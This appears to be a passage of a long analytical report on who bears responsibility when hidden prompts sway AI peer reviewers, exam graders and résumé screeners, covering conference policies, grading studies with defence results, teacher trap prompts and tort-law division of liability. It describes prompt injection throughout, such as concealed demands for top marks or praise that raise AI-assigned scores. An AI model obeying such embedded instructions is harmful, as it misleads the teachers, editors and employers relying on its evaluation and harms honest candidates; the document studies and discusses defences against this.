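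But vicarious liability mainly makes employers pay compensation, whereas ICML's rule imposes a punishment. It also punishes people who, unlike employers, have no control over the offender. A student can't supervise a professor, and the 16 students in the example couldn't reasonably have prevented the offence. Threatening them adds to the deterrent only if the injector or the supervisor cares what happens to them.

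ICML could reject the offending paper and bar whoever hid the prompt from submitting for the next year or two. Future collaborators would then know about the ban before starting a paper with that person. ICML's rule is only that it "might" reject the other papers, so the organisers can already choose to spare them.

The 497 papers raise a different problem, because they contained nothing improper. The best argument for rejecting them is that peer review is an exchange, and this argument doesn't depend on anyone's guilt over the paper itself. A paper receives several reviews, and in return its authors promise that one person will review other papers properly. If that person breaks the promise, the conference can refuse to complete its side of the exchange.

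However, the co-authors had no good way to make sure the reviewer kept the promise. Reviewing is confidential, so a reviewer who showed them the assigned papers to prove the work was honest would have broken another rule. ICML could have let them provide a replacement reviewer, though this would have been difficult partway through the process.

NeurIPS deals with poor reviewing more gradually. It asks the reviewer to fix a bad review, and rejects the reviewer's own papers only as a last resort, for gross negligence. *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* (Chalhoub, 2025, in *Times Higher Education*) similarly recommends guidance for first or inadvertent breaches and stronger penalties for repeated or deliberate ones. A severe penalty for ICML's reviewers was defensible because they had explicitly agreed to the ban, but imposing the same penalty on their co-authors is much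 harder to justify.

### When reviewers blame authors for the organisers' text

Sören Auer at first rejected a NeurIPS 2026 paper because it contained the organisers' hidden detection prompt, The Transmitter reports. He had found the prompt because he sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents. He changed his mind only after he saw another hidden prompt in a second paper and a discussion on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

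The authors could hardly have defended themselves, because the organisers added the hidden prompt after submission. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the prompt in the organisers' copy of her paper. She called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers, who are only the most visible part of a system with bigger problems.

The NeurIPS committee said it had replied to every reviewer who noticed the prompts, telling them not to penalise individual papers. This doesn't help when a reviewer lowers a score without telling the committee. The committee also declined to discuss the prompts in detail, saying that doing so would make them less effective. ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people, which suggests that secrecy matters less than the NeurIPS committee implied.

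Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, which suggests that NeurIPS didn't choose new phrases for each paper. If so, NeurIPS can't calculate its error rate the way ICML did. Suppose one honest review in 100 would contain each of two common phrases, independently. About one in 10,000 would then contain both, or eight in 80,000. That error rate might be acceptable if a match only leads to a closer look at the review, but not if it is the only reason to punish someone.

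NeurIPS could have avoided most of the confusion by telling reviewers to report any hidden text to the organisers and keep scoring the paper on its merits. The organisers have the author's uploaded file, so they can check who added the text. ICLR has a suitable procedure for invented references. An area chair and then the programme chairs check each automatic flag, and authors can appeal.

Shah, who ran ICML's scheme and shared the method with NeurIPS, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of copied AI reviews. Their support for catching careless reviewers is understandable, but it doesn't justify letting an author take the blame for the scheme's hidden prompt.

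### Who answers when the conference allows or supplies the AI?

When a conference permits AI, the reviewer is still responsible for the review. ICML's Policy B makes that responsibility easier to meet by leaving the judgment to the reviewer. If the reviewer asks the AI only what a theorem means or where to find related work, a hidden prompt demanding praise has less opportunity to influence the review. It could still distort an answer, but the reviewer has to read the paper and write the criticisms personally.

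NeurIPS went further in 2026 by supplying an AI tool itself in an experiment that required the consent of reviewers and authors. For each paper, the organisers randomly assigned a reviewer to work without AI, use the tool with little guidance, or use it with more structured guidance. According to NeurIPS's published plan, area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them.

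A conference that supplies the AI tool is the deployer, so it should be responsible for choosing the model and for checking the files before the model reads them. It can also do this far more easily than thousands of separate reviewers can. If hidden text sways the official tool, the conference should arrange a new review. It shouldn't treat reviewers who used the tool as instructed as if they had broken a ban on AI, but a reviewer who never read the paper would still be at fault.

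The experiment logs every exchange with the tool, so a manipulated answer would be much easier to investigate than one from a private chatbot account. The logs replace everyone's identity with random strings, which protects participants and suits research but could make the logs awkward to use as evidence against an author.

Some manipulation involves no hidden text. The NeurIPS handbook warns reviewers about a "gray zone" in which authors adjust visible text to please an AI model. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that the strongest method of rewording an abstract succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had first suggested rejection. The method took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and the result was hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

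Authors would be hard to punish for this, because a clear abstract is good and nobody can easily prove why someone changed a sentence. If the reviewer also used the official tool as instructed, most of the responsibility falls on the conference that decided to rely on it.

### What happens to a paper that has already appeared?

Journals have less power over reviewers than conferences do. A journal's reviewers often have no paper under consideration there, so an editor can do little except stop inviting them. Publishers' rules also vary. Lin notes that Elsevier banned AI in peer review while Springer Nature allowed limited use with disclosure. FirstPrinciples describes enforcement as weak.

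*From Detection to Disclosure* (Zhou and Soulière, 2025) describes a forum on AI dilemmas that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) held in July 2025. COPE doesn't seem to have a specific rule on hidden prompts, but its 2019 retraction guidelines allowed editors to consider retracting a paper published solely because of a compromised or manipulated review. Read strictly, the guidelines would require evidence that the prompt worked.

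In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had hidden a prompt in a revised version of the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher said the paper had breached its editorial policies. The publisher didn't wait for evidence that a reviewer had used AI or that the prompt had affected a review, and nobody has established whether either happened.

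If the research is sound, a new review and a public note about the prompt would have been better than retraction, especially since the editor may have had reviews of an earlier version that the prompt couldn't have influenced. The case for retraction is stronger if the authors' dishonesty gives the editor reason to doubt their data too.

NeurIPS can revoke publication, whereas ICML kept the handful of accepted papers that contained hidden prompts in 2025. The power to revoke lets NeurIPS investigate later instead of choosing between a rushed decision and no penalty. It would be best to use that power only after a new review or clear proof of intent.

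A published paper may not contain the evidence, however. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, in which Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a hidden prompt in a preprint. The journal version didn't contain it. Journals should keep original submissions, because the journal would need the one for this paper to find out whether reviewers had received the prompt.

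Preprint servers can also help preserve the evidence. arXiv doesn't peer-review papers and doesn't seem to have a specific penalty for hidden prompts. But it generally keeps earlier versions available after authors correct or withdraw a paper, so an author can't easily erase a hidden prompt after posting it.

### What universities did

Universities are better able than conferences to find out which author hid a prompt. They can interview everyone on the team, check the history of shared files and discipline one person without punishing the others. A conference that finds a hidden prompt in an anonymous submission may have only a few days before its next deadline.

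The public response to the authors exposed in 2025 was fairly limited. KAIST promised guidelines, and the National University of Singapore said it would deal with its researchers' case under its misconduct rules. None of the universities seems to have announced a penalty for a named author. Misconduct proceedings are often confidential, so universities may have penalized some authors privately.

In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported South Korean guidelines that ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI. These should make future cases easier to decide, but they are weaker grounds for punishing authors who hid prompts in 2025, who could say that no rule mentioned the practice at the time. A university could still rely on its general rules against dishonesty, especially if an author had asked the AI to conceal a paper's weaknesses.

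## Who answers for a grade that a hidden prompt raised?

Universities apply much the same general rules against dishonesty to students as to researchers. But a student depends on the person who marks the work and may not know that an AI is doing the marking. A school can also usually correct a grade long after giving it, while an employer would find it much harder to reverse a hiring decision once the job is filled.

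Nobody seems to have published a well-documented case of a student raising a grade with a hidden prompt. Fluency Security's *Prompt Injection* describes students in China doing it, but names no school and gives no source. Students who succeed have no reason to tell anyone, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### How much hidden prompts raise marks

The largest effects come from ordinary chatbots and older models. Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Is Fooled*, had six chatbots mark 32 real exam answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University. When the chatbots marked one answer at a time, every hidden request for a pass or a top grade succeeded. Requests for a top grade raised the mark by 3.8 to 5.6 points out of 12 on average. However, the researchers had refined the wording in preliminary tests, which a student with only one submission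 couldn't do.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial of Estonia's national exam. GPT-4.1 gave the essays an average of 6.43 more points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 gradings in which stronger models resisted injected text better. The text raised scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, compared with nearly 20 points for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was the least resistant of the stronger models, with rises of over 10 points in some tests on longer papers. The stronger models' output mentioned the injected text in only 1.4% of trials, so a school that buys a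 resistant model protects its grades but learns very little about which students tried to cheat.

In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested five graders on 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in four subjects. Three kinds of injected text raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts on average. The researchers counted any rise as a success, so some of these increases may be due to ordinary variation between gradings.

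They also tried two defences: a written warning in the grading instructions and PIGuard, a separate program that screens each answer before grading. The table shows how often the injected text still raised the mark.

| Grader | Simple text, with warning | Simple text, with PIGuard | Most effective text, with warning | Most effective text, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
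| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

PIGuard did much better, but its figures hold only if the school can restore the correct mark to every answer PIGuard catches. Judging by the published accuracy figures, it also flags about 0.4% of honest work. Nobody knows how many students hide prompts. If the rate were 1%, as in résumés, then for the simple kind of text PIGuard would flag about 94 of 10,000 answers correctly and 37 wrongly. As with flagged résumés, a person should open the file before accusing anyone.

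Programming assignments are easier to protect because a teacher can run the program on test cases, and a hidden message to an AI won't make a broken program pass them. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on incorrect student programs with over 20 kinds of manipulation. The average success rate ranged from 24% to 66% depending on the model, and the most successful combination of method and model reached 97.5%. But the study measured success against the correct mark, so a grader that was merely lenient could look manipulated. Correctness, which test cases can check, was worth 60 of the 100 marks.

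### Does a misconduct code have to mention hidden prompts?

Students normally accept their institution's misconduct rules when they enrol, so a university can punish a hidden prompt without proving fraud or financial loss. These rules commonly include a general ban on deception or on seeking an unfair advantage, and a hidden demand for full marks easily breaks either. Guidance on AI tends to focus on students who use it to do their work. The University of Kentucky (2025), for example, advises teachers on course policies and possible misuse of generative AI in coursework. But a student who hides a demand for full marks can hardly claim to have had no warning, because the only reason to hide it is that the teacher would object.

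US courts don't expect school rules to list every offence. In *Bethel School District v. Fraser* (1986), a pupil suspended for giving a lewd speech argued that he had received no fair warning. The Supreme Court replied that school disciplinary rules "need not be as detailed as a criminal code".

General rules give students much less notice in borderline cases. A student who hides a line asking any AI marker to reveal itself might honestly think this is allowed. A fair response would be a warning, followed by a clearer rule. The rule could forbid any text that a student hides from human readers and intends for software, and state that failed attempts count. The university would still have to show that the student knew about the text, which may be difficult in a group project.

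In England, students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 malpractice cases of all kinds in 2025, according to a letter from the head of the exams regulator Ofqual (Bauckham, 2026, *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*). Losing the whole qualification would be a harsh penalty for a hidden prompt in one minor piece of coursework.

Supervising an exam doesn't prevent a student from hiding a prompt. Ofqual considers supervised exams less exposed to students' misuse of AI because students can't use it in the exam room, but a student needs only a word processor to hide a prompt. The students' computers were offline in the exam that Milani and colleagues modelled.

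### What the teacher and the institution owe

Using AI as the sole marker for a regulated qualification in England breaks the regulator's rules, as Williamson confirms in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the rule also applies where a school or college does the marking. If a teacher leaves the marking of coursework to a chatbot and a hidden prompt raises one grade, the teacher has therefore broken the rule for the whole class. A person should mark all the coursework again, including the honest students' work.

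It is less clear how much a person must do when AI shares the marking. Williamson calls this a key regulatory question and points out that human review can cancel out the time saved. Ofqual is more enthusiastic about using AI to check marks that people have already given. This also limits the damage from a hidden prompt, because an inflated AI score visibly differs from the examiner's mark.

Ofqual's rules don't cover university degrees, so students depend mainly on their own university's rules. In the EU, the AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. From December 2027, institutions that use them will have duties similar to an employer's. Karjus and colleagues conclude that Estonia couldn't fully automate high-stakes exam grading under the Act. However, the Act's introductory text suggests lighter treatment for a system that only checks afterwards whether a teacher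 has departed from their usual grading pattern.

Institutions should also tell students when an AI will mark their work. A job applicant who dislikes an employer's software can apply elsewhere, but a student may need the course and be afraid to annoy the person who marks the next essay. Students therefore also need someone other than the marker to complain to. Watkins argues in *The Dangers of using AI to Grade* that responding to written work carries an assumption that someone will read it. If a teacher secretly lets a chatbot read the work instead, the whole class has a legitimate complaint. As in peer review, that complaint justifies at most a lighter penalty for a student who hid a prompt, and the case for one is stronger if the student had asked about AI marking and received no answer.

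Courts are reluctant to reconsider grades because grading depends on academic judgment. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), which concerned a student's dismissal, the US Supreme Court said judges could override an academic decision only if it departed so far from accepted norms that the person responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A teacher who copies a chatbot's grade without opening the essay comes close to that description, though no court seems to have applied the test to an AI grade.

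Ofqual's head told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received their mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also said appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

A hidden prompt can distort the explanation as well as the mark. In Milani and colleagues' experiment, Copilot gave one answer 3 out of 12 and described it as incomplete and poorly structured. With a hidden request for a top grade added, Copilot gave the same answer 9 and commented that it addressed the key points. DeepSeek also gave that answer 9 but still described the analysis as "critically underdeveloped" in its comment. A teacher who read only the comments might catch DeepSeek's error but would probably miss Copilot's.

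Appeals are a poor way to find inflated grades, because students rarely appeal against a mark that is too high. In Estonia's 2024 upper secondary exam, which people marked, only 96 of 7,672 candidates appealed, and 60% of those appeals raised the score. A student whose hidden prompt worked has no reason to appeal, and classmates normally can't see the file. The teacher or the institution therefore has to be responsible for checking for hidden text.

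### Correcting the grades

A teacher who finds a hidden prompt can do as Judge Spader did with Elliott's motion, and personally grade the visible work before deciding separately on any penalty. Deleting the hidden prompt and running the AI again isn't enough, because AI marks can be badly wrong without any manipulation. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports a study in which all but one of the average AI marks were higher than the human ones. In one case the gap was 40 marks out of 100. Weak essays tended to gain the most, so a new AI mark could still reward the student who cheated.

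Whether classmates lose anything depends on how the school turns marks into grades. For GCSEs and A levels, Ofqual (2026) states that no grade has a quota, so one student's inflated grade doesn't stop another from getting the same grade. But in a class where only the top 10 of 40 students can get an A, a student who cheats their way into the top 10 takes an A from someone else.

When marks are scaled to a fixed average, raising one student's mark slightly lowers everyone else's. Suppose a teacher adjusts the marks of 30 students to keep the class average at 65 out of 100. A hidden prompt raises one mark by 24 points, roughly the average gain in the Estonian test. This raises the class average by 0.8, so the teacher takes 0.8 off everyone's mark. The student who hid the prompt still gains 23.2 points, and the other 29 lose 0.8 each, or 23.2 in total. Most of them won't notice, but one near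 a boundary could drop a grade.

The teacher can correct these losses by recalculating everyone's marks and raising the classmates' grades, without taking anything from another honest student. The institution should do this even after publishing the results. If it has already awarded a scholarship based on the ranking, it may have to fund a second one.

If the teacher uploaded the whole class's work in one conversation, recalculation isn't enough, and the teacher should mark the batch again from the beginning. Milani and colleagues found that batch marking reduced the injector's gain to between 0.4 and 2 points, but the marks and comments often matched less well. They warn that one student's hidden text can also affect neighbouring answers, though they assessed this only qualitatively. Batch marking was unreliable even without hidden text, since four of the six chatbots failed nobody.

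### When the teacher hides the prompt

Teachers also hide prompts, usually to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and submit the answer. In *Detecting Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste in Homework*, Aiersilan (2026) proposes this partly because software for detecting AI writing is unreliable and has penalised non-native English writers.

Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid the word "Madagascar" in a 2026 midterm question about the Industrial Revolution and the digital age. AfroTech reports that 32 of his 35 students lost marks because of it. An honest essay could mention Madagascar, which mines cobalt and nickel for batteries, but 32 honest essays are very unlikely to.

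The greater danger is that an honest student finds the hidden word and takes it for part of the question. Gibson let students appeal and adjusted one student's score because of her device's dark mode. AfroTech reports that dark mode kept the hidden text from appearing, which is odd because white text would normally show up on a dark background.

Students who use screen readers routinely encounter hidden instructions in assignments. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* explains that screen readers don't announce text size or colour by default, so a blind student hears the hidden instruction as part of the assignment. Students who change colours and fonts to make text readable may see it too. If any of these students follow the instruction, their work looks like a chatbot's. Offering a version without the hidden text on request doesn't solve this, because students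 would have to disclose a disability, and some need a screen reader only during a sudden flare-up.

A conference that hides a detection prompt is usually testing reviewers who have agreed to rules about AI. A teacher who hides one is testing students who have to follow the assignment's instructions, and the teacher also decides their grades. The teacher should therefore talk to the student about a match before deducting any marks, and the institution should let someone else hear any appeal.

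Some newer methods might do less harm. Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) describes IntegrityShield, which makes small changes to an assignment's phrasing, formatting or structure to push AI systems towards recognisable mistakes. Changes to the visible wording would at least reach every student in the same form, but hidden formatting could cause the same problems as white text.

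These traps may also stop working. Watkins points out in *Deceptive Assessment Has No Place in Education* that students can tell a chatbot to disregard nonsensical instructions, and that newer models may ignore hidden ones. The traps would then catch mainly students with older tools, along with some who used no AI.

Teachers can test authorship openly instead. Karjus and colleagues suggest adding an oral defence to written exams, in which students show that they understand what they submitted. Spending five minutes with each of Gibson's 35 students would take nearly three hours, but no student would fail for following an instruction the teacher hadn't meant them to hear.

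## How should responsibility be divided when several parties are at fault?

A school can correct a grade before anyone works out who was to blame, but a court awarding compensation has to decide who pays and how much. In the invented hiring case, the employer and the vendor could both respond to the rival's claim by blaming the applicant, who hid the instruction on purpose. Whether that defense works depends on what the employer and the vendor each had a duty to guard against.

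### When a deliberate wrong comes in between

Carelessness sometimes leads to harm only because someone else then does something wrong. Lawyers call that second wrong an intervening act. A deliberate intervening act often breaks the chain of causation, so the careless person doesn't have to pay for the harm. The chain stays intact if the careless person had a duty to guard against the risk of that act.

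The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). Three officers were supervising young offenders on an island in Poole Harbour and went to bed instead of watching them. Seven escaped, took a yacht and damaged another. The Home Office argued that it couldn't be liable for what the offenders chose to do. Lord Reid disagreed, because the theft of a boat was exactly what the officers should have expected. But he set a fairly high standard. The intervening act must have been "very likely to happen", not just foreseeable in the way that winning a lottery is.

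The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). A council's contractors broke a water main and undermined a house, which then stood empty until squatters did nearly £30,000 of damage. The council didn't have to pay for the squatters' damage. Contractors take care around water mains to prevent water damage, and keeping squatters out of the house wasn't the council's job.

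Screening applications is more like guarding the offenders, since applicants have an obvious motive to cheat. At the rates in the hireEZ study, an employer with 2,000 applications should expect about 20 with hidden text, and has a 76% chance of receiving at least one hidden command. Those figures probably meet Lord Reid's test. An employer with 250 applications has only a 16% chance of receiving a hidden command, so it has a better defence against hidden commands than against hidden keywords.

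American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The Supreme Court of California has quoted section 449 of an early version. Under that section, if the risk of a third person's act is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless, the act doesn't end the defendant's liability, even if it was a crime. A vendor that didn't scan for hidden prompts would therefore struggle to avoid liability by blaming whoever inserted one.

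Similar reasoning applies to developers. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, accepts that a user's malicious prompt can displace the developer as the legal cause of harm, but adds that the developer may still share liability for building a tool so easy to exploit.

The injector can't escape responsibility by blaming the recruiter for carelessly accepting the AI's evaluation. Although the recruiter's carelessness came after the hidden prompt, the injector was counting on it, and courts don't treat an intended result as too remote for liability.

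Defeating the intervening-act defence doesn't establish that anyone owed the rival a duty. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue that the third Restatement turns questions of responsibility into questions about dividing damages, without support from the case law. This matters here because the rival's main obstacle is proving a duty of care. Lord Reid himself called economic loss "a different matter", partly because competitors are entitled to harm one another's interests. Job applicants are competitors too, although the law doesn't entitle them to compete by deception.

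### How much checking is worth the cost?

If a court did recognise a duty to the rival, Judge Learned Hand's formula would give a rough idea of how much the employer should have done. Under the formula, a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

Say the employer receives 2,000 applications, of which 1% contain hidden text. One in 50 of those displaces a better candidate, who loses $60,000. The expected loss is

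2,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × $60,000 = $24,000

At ten cents per file, checking 2,000 files would cost $200. Ten cents is a high estimate, about a thousand times the cost of the cheaper detector in the hireEZ study.

The one-in-50 figure is a guess, because nobody has measured how often hidden text displaces a better candidate in real hiring. The comparison should also count only the part of the $24,000 loss that the check prevents. The table shows the comparison under different assumptions.

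| Files with hidden text | Share that displace a better candidate | Share the check catches | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 50 | All | $24,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 50 | Half | $12,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 500 | Half | $1,200 |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | Half | $120 |

The $200 check is worth making in every row except the last. With the original figures, it would pay for itself even if it caught only one hidden prompt in 100. Someone also has to open the flagged files, perhaps 24 including false alarms. At 15 minutes each and $40 an hour, that adds $240 to the cost, which changes the result only if hidden prompts are much rarer or weaker than assumed.

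The formula also limits what the employer has to do. If the scan catches 90% of hidden prompts, the remaining expected loss is $2,400. Having a person spend one minute on each of the 2,000 résumés would cost about $1,330. If that caught half of the prompts the scan missed, it would prevent only $1,200 of loss, so the formula wouldn't require it, though there may be other good reasons to read the résumés.

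An economist might object that the $60,000 isn't really lost, because the injector now earns the salary the rival would have earned. The true cost would then be the difference in how well they do the job, plus the rival's extra months of searching. This objection is fair and is one reason courts are wary of claims for financial loss. But it doesn't excuse an employer that skipped the check, because with 0.4 displaced candidates expected, a $200 check that catches every hidden prompt is worthwhile as long as each displacement does more than $500 of real harm.

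### Dividing the $60,000

Suppose the rival wins, and the jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the injector, who has no money, 20% to the employer and 10% to the vendor. How much the rival collects then depends almost entirely on which rule the court uses to divide liability.

| Rule | Employer owes | Vendor owes | Rival can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
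| Unpaid share reallocated in proportion | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Section 14, applied to the employer | $54,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $60,000 | Up to $60,000 | $60,000 |

Under joint and several liability, an injured person may collect the whole loss from any one of the parties liable for it. That party can then try to recover some of the money from the others. England generally follows this rule, while US states vary widely. Some states divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault, as in the second row.

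Section 14 of the third Restatement's volume on apportionment applies to a party who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort, meaning a deliberate civil wrong. That party owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own, so the employer would owe 20% plus 70%, or $54,000. The rival would first have to establish that the hidden prompt was an intentional tort against them, which is doubtful because any lie the injector told was to the employer.

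Indiana's Supreme Court declined to adopt section 14 in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). A motel owner had hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and given him a master keycard. The man left after two days, and the owner never deactivated the card. About a month after being hired, the man robbed and murdered a guest. The jury put the guest's losses at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to the guest, so the owner owed only $41,400.

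The trial judge ordered a new trial on the percentages, and the Supreme Court upheld that order. But the court held that Indiana's statute required juries to weigh deliberate wrongs alongside careless ones and abolished joint and several liability in such cases. Courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have taken a similar view. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their share of responsibility by citing the deliberate wrong they should have prevented.

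The second group has the better argument. Suppose a software fault, rather than a cheat, had displaced the rival, and the employer and vendor had been just as careless. With no cheat to share the blame, the employer would owe $40,000. Under separate shares, the applicant's cheating cuts that to $12,000, so the employer saves $28,000 because someone else behaved badly. With the *Santelli* jury's 2%, it would owe $1,200. A rule that reduces a careless employer's liability when someone cheats is a poor way to encourage employers to look for cheats.

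The AI model can't bear a share of the responsibility, but jurors may still want to blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 people in the United States act as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system couldn't bear fault and asked for the fault to be divided again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company that deployed it.

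Much of this was rescaling, and only 26 verdicts shifted more blame than rescaling would explain. Even so, three participants who began with identical percentages in the same case, including 40% for the deployer and 15% for the AI, ended with the deployer at 55%, 47% and 30%. On a $60,000 loss, the deployer's share would range from $18,000 to $33,000.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that the victim's compensation depends less on such differences. They also tested whether jurors would invent fault to trigger a rule that favoured the victim, and found that they rarely did. The participants worked alone online, and none of the cases involved deliberate harm, so the study can't establish how much a jury would blame someone who hides a prompt to manipulate an evaluator.

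Dividing fault by percentage might also help a careless employer that sues the injector over a bad hire. American fraud law usually requires the victim's reliance on the lie to be justifiable. Green (2006), in *Apportionment, Victim Reliance, and Fraud*, points out the perverse result that a victim who carelessly relied on a deliberate lie may receive nothing, when the same carelessness about an honest mistake may only reduce the damages. If the employer lost $45,000 and was 20% to blame, comparing fault would give it $36,000.

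Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts will divide responsibility among deployers and developers according to their relative fault. The law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 and counts a vendor that sells a screening tool as a developer. It also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other company. But these provisions apply only to discrimination claims, and the law creates no new joint and several liability.

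### Who should cover the injector's share?

The choice between these rules determines who bears the $42,000 that the injector can't pay. Holding only the injector liable, because the injector cheated intentionally, would leave that loss with the rival, who did nothing wrong. The injector's intent does justify punishing them and making them repay the others if they ever have money.

It also treats blame as a fixed amount to share out. The percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide a single $60,000 loss, but the parties' moral blame has no fixed total.

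A second answer, associated with Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is to put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Taken literally, this rule puts the cost on the injector, who could have prevented the harm at no cost by leaving the text out. But the threat of liability has little effect on people who expect to escape notice or have nothing to lose. It is more useful to ask who can prevent the harm most cheaply among those who will respond to that threat.

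*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports growing agreement among scholars, with various caveats, that developers are better placed than users to prevent AI harms in general. For hidden text in résumés, the vendor is usually best placed, since the developer may never see the original files. If 500 employers each check 2,000 files at ten cents a file, they spend a total of $100,000. A vendor could scan the same million files with the hireEZ detectors for about $240, plus the cost of reviewing doubtful files.

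However, the vendor should not bear the whole cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that sparing any party that can reduce the harm encourages it to do too little. The vendor can scan for hidden text cheaply, but only the employer can give its recruiters enough time to notice that the top-ranked candidate is weak.

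A third answer is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers and proposes that whoever controls a layer be liable when that layer fails. This is fair to the recruiter, who shouldn't answer for a ranking they had no power to change. It also gives companies a reason to agree in advance on who scans the files and who keeps the logs.

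A hidden prompt can succeed without an obvious failure in any one layer, so control shows who could have acted but doesn't settle each party's share of the responsibility. The software extracts all the text as designed, the model follows an instruction, and the recruiter sees the ranking the model produced. A scan, a more resistant model or a careful reader could each have prevented the loss.

The three principles work better together, with each settling a different question. Control should determine who owes a duty, and the cost of prevention should determine how much that duty requires. Intent should determine who is punished and who ultimately repays the others. The party that most clearly failed to guard against hidden text should then be the first to pay the $42,000.

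In the invented case, either company could be the one that should cover the injector's unpaid share. If the vendor promised to scan and didn't, it should cover that share and owe $48,000, leaving the employer with $12,000. If the vendor supplied a working scanner and the employer switched it off, the employer should owe $54,000. If both ignored the problem, dividing the unpaid share in proportion to their fault is fairer than making either pay it all.

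### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may behave in ways they can't foresee or control. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

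*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that the operator of an ordinary machine is usually responsible when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is sometimes responsible when it doesn't. This division is hard to apply to a manipulated evaluator, which may give the employer a false ranking while working normally from the vendor's point of view.

It doesn't follow that there is a gap in responsibility. When the injector is known, someone wanted the result, acted to get it and got it. The injector may not have been able to predict exactly how the model would respond, but an arsonist can't predict exactly how a fire will spread either. The companies couldn't foresee this particular prompt, but they could foresee that applicants would try something like it. The rival lacks somebody with both a legal duty to pay and the money to do so, which is a gap in compensation law rather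 than in responsibility.

The case is harder if nobody ever finds out who injected the prompt, since it may not have come from the applicant. That person is still at fault, but nobody can blame or punish them in practice. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists the "retribution gap" among the problems in this debate. This is the philosopher John Danaher's term for people's wish to punish someone when there is no suitable person to punish. The danger is that they will then punish the recruiter, whose name is on the decision.

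If the injector is unknown, the companies could ask the jury to assign 70% of the fault to a person who will never appear in court to dispute it. That person might not even exist, since the hidden text could be a formatting accident. A company that wants to reduce its share this way should have to prove that somebody hid the text deliberately.

If the employer and vendor both took reasonable care, the rival gets nothing from either. Victims of human wrongdoers can also go uncompensated. In Britain, a body funded by motor insurers compensates people injured by drivers who can't be traced. A similar fund for displaced applicants would be hard to run, because its administrators would have to decide who would otherwise have got each job.

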